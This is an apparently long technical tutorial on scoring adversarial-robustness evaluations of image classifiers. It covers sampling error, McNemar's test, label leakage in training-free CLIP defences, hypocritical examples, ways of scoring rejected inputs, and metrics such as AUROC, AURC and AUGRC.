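Random samples vary too. ImageNet attacks take a lot of computation, and Ozbulak and colleagues found that most studies use only a subset of the images. If the robust accuracy is $p$ on $n$ randomly chosen images, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the score on the sample and the score on an unlimited supply of similar images. For B's 57% on 1,000 images, it is about 1.6 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 54% to 60%. On all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, it would be 0.5 points.

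The standard error grows when the denominator shrinks. C's 65% on 800 clean-correct images has a standard error of 1.7 points. The seven-model filter would leave only 380 of the 1,000 images, and a score of 60% on those would have a standard error of 2.5 points. An evaluator who plans to report on a subset therefore needs to start with more images.

Comparing two defences on the same images is usually more precise than these figures suggest, because the images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Suppose that B and C had these results under attack:

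| | C right | C wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B right | 440 | 130 | 570 |
| B wrong | 80 | 350 | 430 |
| Total | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

McNemar's test uses only the 210 images on which the defences disagree. If they were equally good, each would be expected to win about half of these. With $n_B$ images that only B gets right and $n_C$ that only C gets right, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{n_B-n_C}{\sqrt{n_B+n_C}}=\frac{130-80}{\sqrt{210}}\approx 3.45$$

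If the defences were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 6 times in 10,000. A test that treated the two scores as coming from separate samples would give $z\approx2.25$, which corresponds to about 250 times in 10,000. The advantage of comparing the defences image by image depends on how often they fail on the same images. If only B were right on 290 images and only C on 240, the scores would still be 57% and 52%, but $z$ would fall to 2.17.

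McNemar's test can't compare C's 65% with B's 60%, because the two rates cover different images. The evaluator can apply the test to only the images whose clean versions both defences label correctly, or keep the two rates and use the bootstrap. Each bootstrap repetition draws 1,000 rows at random from the log, with repeats allowed, and recalculates both rates. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the differences between the rates shows how uncertain C's lead is.

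These methods account only for random variation in which images are sampled. They can't correct for hand-picked images or a weak attack, either of which can shift a score by far more than a few points.

Even the full test set is too small to separate some defences with certainty. The top two models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard have robust accuracies of 73.71% and 73.10%, a difference of 61 images in 10,000. By McNemar's test, the lead is significant at the 5% level only if the two models disagree on fewer than about 970 images, and the number of disagreements can't be calculated from the two accuracies alone.

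## Samples that were wrong before the attack and count as robust after it

The defence mislabelled 100 of the 1,000 images in the log when they were clean, but labelled 30 of those 100 correctly after the attack. An evaluator who counts every correct label after the attack gives the defence 3 extra points for these images. Leakage means counting a clean-incorrect sample as a robustness success because the defence happens to label it correctly after the attack.

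Under the formula for robust accuracy, a sample that was misclassified before the attack cannot count as robust, because the ε-ball contains the unchanged input. But many evaluations score only the input that the attack returned. This makes little difference when an ordinary classifier is attacked directly, since an attack that increases the classifier's error is unlikely to correct a wrong label. It matters much more when the evaluator generates the attacked inputs against an undefended model and then passes them to a defence that changes the prediction, because the defence can change it to the correct label for an image that was already misclassified before the attack.

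Let $c$ be the clean accuracy of the defended system, $r$ the share of images that it labels correctly both before and after the attack, and $q$ the share of clean-incorrect images that come out right. The score on the returned inputs is

$$A=r+(1-c)\,q$$

If a model has a clean accuracy of 50%, a defence that corrects a fifth of its wrong predictions gains 10 points of apparent robustness. If the defence truly withstands the attack on 30% of images, the evaluator reports 40%. With a clean accuracy of 94%, correcting the same fifth would add only 1.2 points. Leakage is therefore mostly a problem for models that make many errors on clean inputs.

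### How a correction can overshoot

CLIP is one such model. It learned from pictures and their captions to turn pictures and text into lists of numbers, called features, so that a picture and a matching phrase get similar features. To classify a picture, the user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a tiger", and CLIP picks the phrase whose feature is most similar to the picture's. CLIP can do this without training on the dataset it is tested on, but it makes many mistakes, and a tiny perturbation can break most of its correct answers.

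*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) sorts defences for these models into training-time defences, test-time adaptation and training-free defences. Training-time defences usually rely on adversarial training, which takes a lot of computation. The evidence of leakage comes mainly from training-free defences that correct the image's feature. *On the Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Tong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of these, which later papers call AOM. *Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness* (Brahma and Biswas, 2026) built on it with DefendCLIP.

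Both defences add random noise to several copies of the picture and average the copies' features to get an anchor, $f_{\text{anc}}$. They then move the picture's own feature $f$ towards the anchor and past it:

$$\tilde f=f+\alpha\,(f_{\text{anc}}-f)$$

With $\alpha=1$ the feature ends up at the anchor, and with the usual setting of 1.2 it moves past the anchor by a fifth of the original distance. AOM corrects every input, whereas DefendCLIP corrects only those whose features move much more under strong noise than under weak noise, which is typical of attacked pictures.

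The correction can fix a mislabelled picture only because it was attacked. Suppose, as a simplified example, that features lie on a line and CLIP gives the right label when the feature is above 0 and a wrong one when it is below. A clean picture sits at −1, so CLIP mislabels it. The attack pushes the feature away from the true label, to −6. If averaging over noise undoes the attack, the anchor is at −1. The feature is 5 away from the anchor, so with $\alpha=1.4$ the correction moves it by 7, from −6 to +1, and CLIP now gives the right label. Without the attack, the feature and the anchor would both be at −1, so the correction would do nothing and the label would still be wrong.

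In this example, the correction always moves the feature past its clean position by $(\alpha-1)$ times the distance the attack moved it, so a stronger attack produces more correct labels. Real features have hundreds of dimensions and noise only partly undoes an attack, so the effect is less regular in practice.

### The ReACT-CLIP audit

In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) measured leakage in AOM and DefendCLIP on 12 datasets with 142,606 test pictures in total. The datasets cover everyday objects (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL10, Caltech101 and Caltech256), pets, flowers, food, cars, aircraft, textures and satellite images. Undefended CLIP's clean accuracy averages 66.5% across them. They ran PGD against undefended CLIP on every picture, whether or not CLIP had labelled it correctly, with budgets of 1/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. Then they applied the correction with different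 amounts of noise and with $\alpha$ between 0 and 2.4.

With $\alpha=0$, which means no correction, none of the clean-incorrect pictures came out right. The number rose steeply with $\alpha$, and at its peak the correction gave the right label to about two-thirds of the pictures that CLIP had originally mislabelled. Once $\alpha$ reached about 1.4 to 1.5, the average accuracy under attack was higher than CLIP's accuracy with no attack at all. The table gives the highest averages at $\alpha=2.4$, and the effect on DefendCLIP at its published settings:

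| Budget | Highest accuracy with leakage, $\alpha=2.4$ | DefendCLIP without leakage | Points that leakage adds to DefendCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 73.5% | 47.4% | 3.7 |
| 4/255 | 81.9% | 46.9% | 4.5 |
| 8/255 | 80.6% | 28.1% | 2.3 |
| 16/255 | 85.3% | 10.6% | 0.5 |

When a model scores 66.5% on clean pictures and 85.3% under the strongest attack, something is obviously wrong. The problem is less obvious with DefendCLIP's published settings, where leakage raises the score at 4/255 from about 47% to about 51%, a plausible result. The effect shrinks at larger budgets because a fixed amount of noise no longer undoes the attack. When Malik and colleagues rescored the same runs, counting only pictures that undefended CLIP had labelled correctly when clean, no setting scored above 66.5%.

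They also found that leakage adds the most points on datasets where CLIP makes the most clean errors. This can be roughly checked on two datasets against DefendCLIP's own paper, which used the same kind of attack at 4/255. On CIFAR-10, where CLIP mislabels about 15% of clean pictures, Brahma and Biswas report 77.8% under attack, and the rescored figure is 70.1%. On CIFAR-100, where CLIP mislabels about 43%, the figures are 45.3% and 34.4%. The differences are 7.6 and 10.9 points, so the dataset with more clean errors loses more. The loss is not proportional to the errors, perhaps because a shifted feature is less likely to land on the right class among 100. Small differences between the two groups' attacks could also contribute, but their clean accuracies for DefendCLIP agree to within 0.2 points on both datasets.

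As a control in their audit, Malik and colleagues applied DefendCLIP's correction directly to the clean pictures that CLIP mislabels. Almost none were then labelled correctly, whatever the amount of noise. When they attacked the same pictures before correcting them, tens of thousands got the right label. The correction evidently doesn't repair CLIP's mistakes by itself, and it produces the extra correct labels only when it has an attack to reverse.

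### Problems that remain after the rescoring

The audit appears in ReACT-CLIP, a paper that proposes a rival defence of the same name, and the rescoring lowers the scores of two competitors. However, the paper scores its own defence by the same rule, and the choice of rule doesn't seem to favour it. That defence uses the same kind of correction, with $\alpha=2$, so leakage would probably have raised its score at least as much.

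The rule still allows some leakage because it uses undefended CLIP to decide which pictures were classified correctly before the attack, and a defence can misclassify some of those pictures even without an attack. AOM does this often. Its average clean accuracy is 50.6%, but its rescored accuracy at 1/255 is 55.9%. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is 55.1% and its rescored accuracy at 4/255 is 74.3%, so at least 19 points of the 74.3% must come from pictures that AOM misclassifies when they are clean.

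ReACT-CLIP's average accuracy rises from 58.5% at 1/255 to 61.0% at 4/255, although an attacker with the larger budget can use every perturbation that the smaller one allows. Malik and colleagues explain that weak attacks are harder to tell from clean inputs, so the defence leaves some of them uncorrected. This is reasonable, but it means that 58.5% is also an upper bound on accuracy at every larger budget. None of these attacks targets the defence itself, and an adaptive attack would probably lower the scores further.

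### Evidence from other groups

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, found the same effect independently and drew the opposite conclusion. Their defence, DBD, applies 31 transformations, such as cropping, compression and blurring, to a picture and measures how its feature moves. The features of clean pictures scatter, while those of attacked pictures mostly move in one direction. If the movement is consistent enough, DBD pushes the feature further that way. DBD's average accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack on undefended CLIP at 4/255 was higher than the clean accuracy on both of their dataset groups.

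Liu and colleagues explain that an attack guided by the true label leaves information about that label in the picture, and that their defence uses this information. This is essentially the mechanism the audit describes, though they present it as an advantage. Their result supports the mechanism but can't show how much label information leaks in AOM or DefendCLIP.

The DefendCLIP paper also shows a sign of leakage. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, Brahma and Biswas report 31.1% accuracy on clean images and 37.9% on attacked ones, so at least 6.8 points must be leakage. The gain over CLIP printed in the same row doesn't match the 37.9%, but the average for all 15 datasets matches it, so the gain is probably the misprint.

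A model can score slightly higher on attacked pictures than on clean ones even without any correction. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned version of CLIP had 17.2% accuracy on clean pictures of scenes and 17.8% on attacked ones. An attack that uses the true label shouldn't raise the accuracy of the model it directly targets, so the attacked pictures may have been made against the original CLIP. The difference is only 0.6 points, which is too small to support a strong conclusion.

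An attack can reveal the true label to the classifier. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet classifier on pictures altered by a single-step attack and then tested it with the same attack. Its accuracy was much higher on the attacked pictures than on the clean ones. They called this label leaking and suggested that the classifier had learned to recognise the simple pattern the attack adds, which depends on the true label. The effect vanished when they used an attack with many steps or one that didn't use the true label.

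Attacks with many steps do not prevent leakage in the CLIP defences. A likely reason is that these defences estimate the direction of the attack afresh for each picture, so they don't need to have learned a particular pattern. The other remedy, which Kurakin and colleagues recommend, still looks useful. It replaces the true label in the attack with the label that the model predicts. This changes nothing for pictures that the attacked model already gets right, because the two labels are the same. When the model gets a picture wrong, the attack would push away from the wrong label, and a correction that reversed the push would mostly lead back to it. An evaluator could use this as a second control, to test whether the leakage depends on the true label or would occur with any perturbation.

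Kurakin and colleagues also looked again at an older classifier of handwritten digits and found that it had leaked 79 labels in a test set of 10,000. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused many more errors than it corrected. Accuracy that is higher under attack than on clean inputs proves leakage, but leakage can also occur when it is lower.

### Whether the extra right answers should count

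Someone who needs the right label has no obvious reason to care how the defence produced it. By this argument, a defence that outputs "frog" for a picture of a frog should get credit even if the undefended model output "deer".

Samples that the undefended model gets wrong can reasonably count as robust if the defence also corrects them without an attack. Clean accuracy already includes these gains. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) compares several test-time defences for CLIP. One of them, TTE, combines predictions over transformed copies of a picture and raises clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 65.0% to 72.9%. Users get this improvement on ordinary pictures, so the ones TTE also labels correctly under attack should count towards its robust accuracy, even if undefended CLIP gets them wrong.

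The anchor correction fails this test. In the no-attack control, it fixed almost none of CLIP's mistakes, and AOM lowers average clean accuracy by about 16 points. Users could get the extra correct labels only by attacking their own images first, and the attack requires the true label, which is what they would need the classifier to find.

The higher score applies when an attacker perturbs every picture without checking whether the model already gets it wrong. But an attacker with a copy of CLIP can easily check this and leave the misclassified pictures unchanged. Robust accuracy is a worst-case measure, so it shouldn't depend on the attacker skipping this check.

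### Perturbations that make a bad model look good

A model's wrong predictions are easy to correct deliberately by altering its inputs. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020) study someone who alters the test images so that a poor model passes its checks before deployment. They call this person a false friend and the altered images hypocritical examples. A hypocritical example lies within ε of an input that the model misclassifies, but the model labels it correctly. They find these examples by running PGD in reverse, so that each step reduces the model's loss on the true label.

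The results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are striking:

| Model | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy on hypocritical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.4% | 100% |
| Same design, trained with 90% noisy labels | 9.8% | 100% |
| Small network with no training at all | 8.6% | 99.6% |

Almost every picture that these models misclassify has a close neighbour that they classify correctly, so finding one such neighbour is not evidence of robustness. Tao and colleagues define hypocritical risk as the share of samples with a correct label somewhere in the ε-ball, whereas robust accuracy requires the correct label everywhere in the ball. An evaluator who counts a clean-incorrect sample as robust because the model classifies one perturbed version correctly is mixing the two measures.

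Leakage in the CLIP defences resembles what a false friend does deliberately, but it happens by accident. The attack moves the feature away from the true label, and the correction reverses the movement and overshoots, so the feature ends up closer to the true label than it was at the start. The correction doesn't need the true label itself, as a false friend does, but only an attack that used it.

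Adversarial training reduces the risk from false friends, but Tao and colleagues found that a considerable risk remains. They also found that, for adversarially trained models, turning a wrong label into the right one is much easier than turning a right label into a particular wrong one. Evaluators should therefore get their clean pictures from a trusted source. If a false friend has already altered the supposedly clean pictures, comparing results before and after the attack won't reveal it.

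### How to score without leakage

With the defended system's clean and attacked outcomes both in the log, the evaluator should count a picture as robust only if both labels are right. For a defence that wraps an existing model, it also helps to record what the undefended model says about the clean picture. Suppose that an evaluator does this for 1,000 pictures, with a defence that always gives a label, and gets these invented results:

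| Undefended model, clean picture | Pictures | Defence right when clean | Defence right after attack | Defence right both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 500 | 480 | 310 | 300 |
| Wrong | 500 | 10 | 100 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 490 | 410 | 308 |

The score on the returned inputs is 41.0%, but the robust accuracy is at most 30.8%. The 10.2-point difference is leakage from 102 pictures. The undefended model also gets 92 of them wrong, and the defence causes the other 10 to be misclassified when clean. Excluding only the pictures that the undefended model gets wrong would remove the 92 but keep the 10, as happened with AOM.

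The second row contains the no-attack control. Of the 500 pictures that the undefended model gets wrong, the defended model classifies 10 correctly without an attack and 100 with one. If the defence were better at recognising these pictures, it would get at least roughly as many right without the attack. The 10 are a real gain in clean accuracy, and 8 of them are still classified correctly under attack and count as robust.

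Some evaluators, including Malik and colleagues, pass the pictures in the second row to the defence without attacking them. This prevents leakage from those pictures, but if the evaluator still counts right labels, all 10 repaired pictures count as robust, including the 2 that an attack would break. For a defence like TTE, which repairs many more pictures, the error could be several points. It is safer to attack every picture and require both labels to be right.

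Defences that use random noise may give the same picture different labels on different runs. Running the clean pictures through the defence two or three times shows how many labels change without any attack. A difference of about that size between the clean and attacked results may come from this randomness alone.

The report should give both rows, not just the totals. The first row, 300 of 500, shows how well the defence protects the undefended model's correct answers, and the second, 8 of 500, shows how many of that model's mistakes the defence really repairs. The report should also include the 100, labelled as right answers after the attack, so that readers can compare the results with older papers that counted them.

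## Scoring rejected clean inputs and setting the threshold

In the log of 1,000 images, the defence mislabelled 100 clean images and rejected another 50, of which its classifier would have labelled 30 correctly and 20 wrongly. Ordinary users bear the cost of these rejections even if nobody ever attacks the system, and papers score them in at least three ways:

| Rule for a rejected clean input | Calculation | Clean error |
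|---|---|---|
| Always an error | (100 + 50) / 1,000 | 15.0% |
| An error only if the classifier's label was right | (100 + 30) / 1,000 | 13.0% |
| Left out of the count | 100 / 950 | 10.5% |

This defence had a 12.0% error without the option to reject. Rejecting inputs raised the error by 3 percentage points, raised it by 1 point or lowered it by 1.5 points, depending on the rule.

### What a developer gains by rejecting

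Tramèr's measure, robust accuracy with detection, requires the right label on the clean input, so every clean rejection is an error. Adding rejections can therefore never lower the clean error, and can help only under attack.

The 13.0% comes from $E_D$, a measure in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists* (Abbasi and Gagné, 2017). Their defence combines networks that each specialise in some of the classes with one network trained on all of them, and it rejects an input when the combined confidence is low. They describe $E_D$ as covering the clean samples that the system misclassifies and the rejected ones that it would have classified correctly. Their printed formula, however, adds 1 for every output that differs from the true label, including every rejection, and another 1 if the rejected label was right. The 30 lost labels then count twice, and the clean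 error comes to 18.0%. Anyone who reuses the measure should state the counting rule in words.

Suppose the classifier's label for an input has probability $p$ of being right. Under the verbal version of $E_D$, giving the label adds $1-p$ to the expected error and rejecting the input adds $p$. Rejecting therefore gives a lower expected error when the label is more likely to be wrong than right.

If rejected inputs are left out of the denominator, as in the measure that Stutz and colleagues use, rejecting an input improves the score far more often. It lowers the error whenever the input is more likely to be misclassified than the average accepted input. A developer can keep rejecting inputs until the defence accepts only a few very easy images and has an error of 0%. Reports of the 10.5% error should therefore include the coverage, which is 95.0% on clean images here.

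The rule can change which of two real classifiers looks better. Stutz and colleagues report clean errors on CIFAR-10 with and without the option to reject, for a threshold meant to reject 1% of the clean-correct images. If it rejected exactly 1%, the errors under the other two rules follow by arithmetic:

| Classifier | No rejection | Always an error | Error only if the label was right | Left out of the count |
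|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 8.3% | 9.2% | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| Adversarial training, half of each batch clean | 16.6% | 17.4% | 16.0% | 15.5% |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 10.1% | 11.0% | 7.3% | 6.7% |

The confidence-calibrated classifier does better than the ordinary network in the last two columns and worse in the first two. It rejects about 4.6% of all clean images, and it would have mislabelled roughly four-fifths of these. Counting every rejection as an error hides this, because rejecting 1% of the correctly classified clean images then always reduces clean accuracy to 99% of its value without rejection, no matter how many wrong labels the threshold also removes.

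### Whether avoiding a wrong label deserves credit

There is a good case for giving rejections some credit, since a rejection is often safer than a wrong label. But full credit makes a rejection worth as much as a correct label. Under either of the more lenient rules, a classifier that labels half of its clean inputs correctly and rejects the other half would have a clean error of 0%, while one that always answers and is right 95% of the time would have a clean error of 5%. Most users would probably prefer the second classifier.

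The credit in $E_D$ also depends on a label that nobody sees. If a developer changed the hidden labels of the 30 lost images so that all were wrong, the defence's clean error would fall from 13.0% to 10.0%, even though its users would get exactly the same outputs as before.

A simpler method is to weight rejections by how harmful they are. If a rejection does $c$ times as much harm as a wrong label, the weighted error rate for the log is $(100+50c)/1{,}000$. This equals the 12.0% error without rejection when $c$ is 0.4, the share of the rejected images that the classifier would have mislabelled. When $c$ is below 0.4, the option to reject helps even without an attacker. It may be well below that for a user who can easily deal with a rejection, but could be much higher for a driver who has to take the wheel.

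An evaluator rarely knows $c$, so it seems best to use the error with every rejection counted as the main clean score, since a developer can't improve it by rejecting more. The coverage and the split of 30 and 20 belong beside it, so that readers can apply their own price. (Rejections of attacked inputs raise a separate question of price.)

### Fixing the threshold on clean images

Most detectors compute a score for each input and compare it with a threshold. In the method from Stutz and colleagues, the score is the classifier's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any class. Changing the threshold changes every result in the evaluation, so the evaluator needs to set it in a way that does not depend on the attack.

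Stutz and colleagues hold out the last 1,000 test images to set the threshold. Using only the images that the classifier labels correctly when clean, they choose a threshold that rejects at most 1% of them. If the classifier gets 880 of the 1,000 right, the threshold may reject at most 8 of those, so it is set at the ninth-lowest confidence. For their classifier on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the threshold was about 0.6. They then keep the threshold fixed and measure errors on other test images.

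The developer sets the threshold without using any attacked images, because tuning it on them would fit it to one attack, and a real attacker can use another. Abbasi and Gagné, for example, plot their error rates for every threshold and highlight a confidence of 0.5, because most of the attacked images that their ensemble misclassified fell below it. But they made all of those images against a different network. An attacker who targeted the ensemble itself and its confidence might well get more misclassified images above 0.5.

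A threshold set on 1,000 images is slightly uncertain. If 880 of them are clean-correct and the target rejection rate is 1%, the standard error is about 0.3 points, so the true rate on new images could plausibly be between 0.3% and 1.7%. The evaluator should report the rejection rate on the test images as well as the target.

The clean images also have to resemble the ones the system will receive in use. Addepalli and colleagues added random noise of 1/255 to CIFAR-10 images, about as much as slight dirt on a camera might cause. The confidence-calibrated classifier rejected 78.6% of the noisy images, although an ordinary network labelled 92.4% of them correctly. Limiting rejections to 1% of clean photographs evidently does little to limit rejections of slightly worse ones.

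### The false-positive rate and its denominators

The usual name for the share of clean inputs that a detector rejects is the false-positive rate. A "positive" is an input that the detector flags, and it is false if nobody attacked the input. For the log, papers could report at least three values:

| Rejected images counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | All 1,000 clean images | 5.0% |
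| The 30 with a right label | The 880 clean images with a right label | 3.4% |
| The 30 with a right label | All 1,000 clean images | 3.0% |

Stutz and colleagues limit the rate in the middle row, and Addepalli and colleagues limit the one in the last row. The terms are also confusing because Stutz and colleagues call the clean-correct images the positives. Their "99% true positive rate" means the defence keeps 99% of the clean-correct images, and their "false positive rate" is the share of adversarial examples it accepts. A low false positive rate is good under either definition, so a reader can easily compare two numbers that measure different things.

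### Two thresholds that are far apart

Addepalli and colleagues let each defence reject correctly classified clean images, up to 10% of all clean images. They cite the confidence-calibrated method for the idea, but their limit is much looser. One of their adversarially trained classifiers classifies 83.80% of the CIFAR-10 test set correctly. Of these 8,380 images, the 99% rule would let it reject 83, while the 10% rule lets it reject 1,000, or 11.9%.

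The limit is set as a share of all images so that every defence may lose the same number of correct answers, whatever its accuracy. As a side effect, less accurate classifiers may reject a larger proportion of their correct answers. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of classifier is right on only 56.13% of clean images, and the limit allows it to reject 17.8% of those correctly classified images.

The total number of rejections is larger still, since the threshold also rejects images the classifier would have mislabelled. If each defence used its full allowance, the accuracies before and after rejection imply that the CIFAR-10 classifier rejected about 20% of all clean images, roughly half of which it would have labelled correctly, and that the CIFAR-100 classifier rejected about 38%. Their accuracies on accepted images, 91.93% and 74.30%, are much higher than before rejection, but a user of the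 CIFAR-100 classifier would get no answer for more than a third of clean images.

A looser threshold also makes a defence look better under attack. Without rejection, the six attacks that Addepalli and colleagues ran fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier on 50.9% of images. With the 10% rule, they fooled the same network on 42.0%, although the share of images that it labelled correctly under every attack fell from 49.1% to 44.0%. Under the same rule, a rival adversarially trained classifier was fooled on 39.1%. The threshold can therefore move the score by about 9 points, while the two classifiers differ by only about 3. If one paper used the 99% rule and another the 10% rule, readers couldn't tell from the scores which defence was better.

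A fair comparison requires resetting every defence's threshold by the same rule, though that rule may suit some defences better than others. Addepalli and colleagues tested the confidence-calibrated classifier at a 10% limit, noting that its developers had claimed their results at 1%. At the looser limit it probably rejects around 18% of clean images, compared with about 4.6% at the limit it was designed for. Results for all the defences at both limits would be useful. Stutz and colleagues also tried keeping 98% and 95% of the correctly classified clean images, and found that their results improved only slightly.

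Addepalli and colleagues set their thresholds on the test set itself to make the match exact, and they recommend using held-out images in practice. This shortcut is fairly harmless because it fits one number to 10,000 clean images. With 1,000 held-out images and a 10% target, the rates on the test set would typically miss the target by about one percentage point, in different directions for different defences.

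### The ROC curve and its area

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how a detector performs at every threshold. The horizontal axis gives the share of clean inputs that the detector flags (the false-positive rate), and the vertical axis gives the share of attacked inputs that it flags. The curve runs from 0% on both axes, where the threshold is so lax that nothing is flagged, to 100% on both, where it is so strict that everything is. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to plot this curve for defences that can reject inputs. Readers can then look up the share of attacked inputs flagged at whatever false-positive rate they can tolerate, and compare two detectors at the same rate even if their developers chose different thresholds.

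Many papers report only the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attacked input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing.

Stutz and colleagues plot the curve but decline to report the area, because they consider it unacceptable to reject more than a small fraction of clean-correct images. Most of the area comes from thresholds that reject far more. Two invented detectors show how much this can matter, with straight lines between the points:

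| Clean inputs flagged | Attacked inputs flagged by P | Attacked inputs flagged by Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 55% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Area under the curve | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Q has by far the larger area. But if users will tolerate only 1% false positives, Q lets 90% of the attacked inputs through and P only 50%. This objection seems right for any system with a firm limit on false positives, and the evaluator should then report the point at that limit. The whole curve is still worth plotting, since other users may tolerate 10%.

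The attacked inputs used to plot the curve also have to come from an adaptive attack. Otherwise, the curve may only show that the detector recognises inputs that weren't designed to evade it.

### Ranking right and wrong labels

A detector's ROC curve shows how well the detector separates attacked inputs from clean ones. A user may care more about how well it separates misclassified inputs from correctly classified ones, whatever caused the errors. Researchers in selective classification, which studies classifiers that may decline to answer, measure this with the risk–coverage curve.

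To draw the curve, the evaluator sorts the $n$ test inputs from highest to lowest confidence and accepts them one at a time. After $i$ inputs, the coverage is $i/n$ and the selective risk is the number of wrong labels so far divided by $i$. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) defines the area under this curve, AURC, as the mean selective risk over the $n$ evenly spaced coverages. AURC estimates the expected error on accepted inputs when the coverage is picked at random.

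Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this average gives far too much weight to a few confident errors. They divide the number of wrong accepted labels by $n$ instead of $i$ to get the generalized risk, which is the share of all inputs on which the system gives a wrong label without warning. For the log of 1,000 clean images, the selective risk is the 10.5% from the beginning of this section, and the generalized risk is 10.0%. The area under the generalized risk curve is the AUGRC, and lower values are better.

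Five inputs are enough to calculate both. Suppose that, from the most confident to the least, their labels are right, wrong, right, right and wrong:

| Inputs accepted | Coverage | Last label accepted | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | right | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | wrong | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | right | 33.3% | 20% |
| 4 | 80% | right | 25% | 20% |
| 5 | 100% | wrong | 40% | 40% |

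The AURC is the mean of the selective risks, 0.297. For the AUGRC, the evaluator joins the generalized risks with straight lines, starting from 0% at zero coverage. The area under these lines is the AUGRC, 0.16.

Traub and colleagues also derive the AUGRC from two simpler quantities. Let $a$ be the accuracy without rejection, and $A$ the probability that a randomly chosen right label has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. $A$ is again the area under a ROC curve, this time for telling right labels from wrong ones. Then

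$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-A)\,a\,(1-a)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

In the example, $a$ is 0.6. The right label has the higher confidence in four of the six pairs of a right and a wrong label, so $A$ is 2/3. Each term is 0.08, so the AUGRC is again 0.16. The first term comes from imperfect ranking, and the second remains even if every wrong label ranks below every right one. If the confidences were random, the AUGRC would be half the error rate, or 0.20 here.

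Moving an error up one place in the confidence ranking raises the AURC more near the top than near the bottom, but raises the AUGRC by the same amount anywhere. Moving the confident error from second place to first would raise the AURC by 0.2, whereas moving an error from fifth place to fourth would raise it by only 0.05. Either move would add 0.04 to the AUGRC. With 10,000 inputs, a swap at the top of the ranking changes the AURC 9,999 times as much as a swap at the bottom.

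This affects real comparisons. Traub and colleagues describe two confidence scores on CIFAR-10, one of which came with higher accuracy and a better ranking but had the worse AURC, because a few of its 446 errors had very high confidence. Those images were ambiguous or mislabelled in the dataset, so the AURC was partly measuring labelling mistakes. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets.

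AUGRC has the same weakness that led Stutz and colleagues to reject the area under the ROC curve. It averages over every coverage, including ones so low that nobody would use the system. Traub and colleagues accept that a particular application needs a result at a fixed threshold, and suggest leaving out of the area any coverages known to be irrelevant. AUGRC is probably most useful for comparing methods before anyone has chosen a threshold.

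### A benchmark of robust classifiers that can reject

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, July 2026) is a benchmark that applies these measures to adversarially trained classifiers. The researchers trained networks with six existing methods and one of their own, EV-AT. They used two network designs, two datasets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and four ways of varying the training images, and trained each model three times from different random starts. Within each comparison, they kept the network, training length and perturbation budget the same. They tested every model on clean images, on images with common faults such as blur and noise, and under attack, mainly with AutoAttack at 8/255.

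EV-AT trains the network to output an amount of evidence for each class. The total evidence indicates how sure the network is, and the training penalises changes in the evidence between a clean picture and an attacked one. Of the existing methods, those with AWP in their names also perturb the network's weights during training. IKL-AT and TRADES-EMFF are recent methods related to TRADES.

The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for the larger network and the simplest variation of the training images. The last three columns are for attacked images, with AUGRC multiplied by 100. The last column is the AUGRC each classifier would have if it ranked its errors perfectly, calculated with the formula from Traub and colleagues.

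| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Ranking of errors ($A$) | AUGRC | AUGRC with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.11% | 51.63% | 97.49% | 12.32 | 11.70 |
| The same with AWP | 85.28% | 53.57% | 96.56% | 11.64 | 10.78 |
| TRADES | 84.53% | 52.92% | 93.01% | 12.82 | 11.08 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.89% | 55.85% | 93.88% | 11.26 | 9.75 |
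| IKL-AT | 85.04% | 56.18% | 93.21% | 11.27 | 9.60 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 84.97% | 50.35% | 93.19% | 14.03 | 12.33 |
| EV-AT | 88.16% | 55.38% | 96.98% | 10.70 | 9.95 |

Sournac and colleagues conclude that classifiers that are more accurate under attack do not reliably rank their errors better. The clearest example is TRADES, which is 1.3 points more accurate under attack than standard adversarial training. That would lower its AUGRC by about 0.6 if both ranked their errors perfectly. But TRADES ranks its errors worse, which adds about 1.1, so its AUGRC ends up 0.5 higher. A user who can reject inputs might therefore prefer the classifier with the lower robust accuracy.

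Their own example is less convincing. They cite IKL-AT and TRADES-AWP as accurate under attack but comparatively weak in AUGRC, yet these two have the lowest AUGRC of the six existing methods in the table. The two methods' ranking is worse than that of standard adversarial training, but their higher accuracy more than makes up for it. Most of the AUGRC under attack comes from accuracy alone, because these classifiers mislabel almost half of the attacked images. Evaluators interested in the ranking should report $A$ as well.

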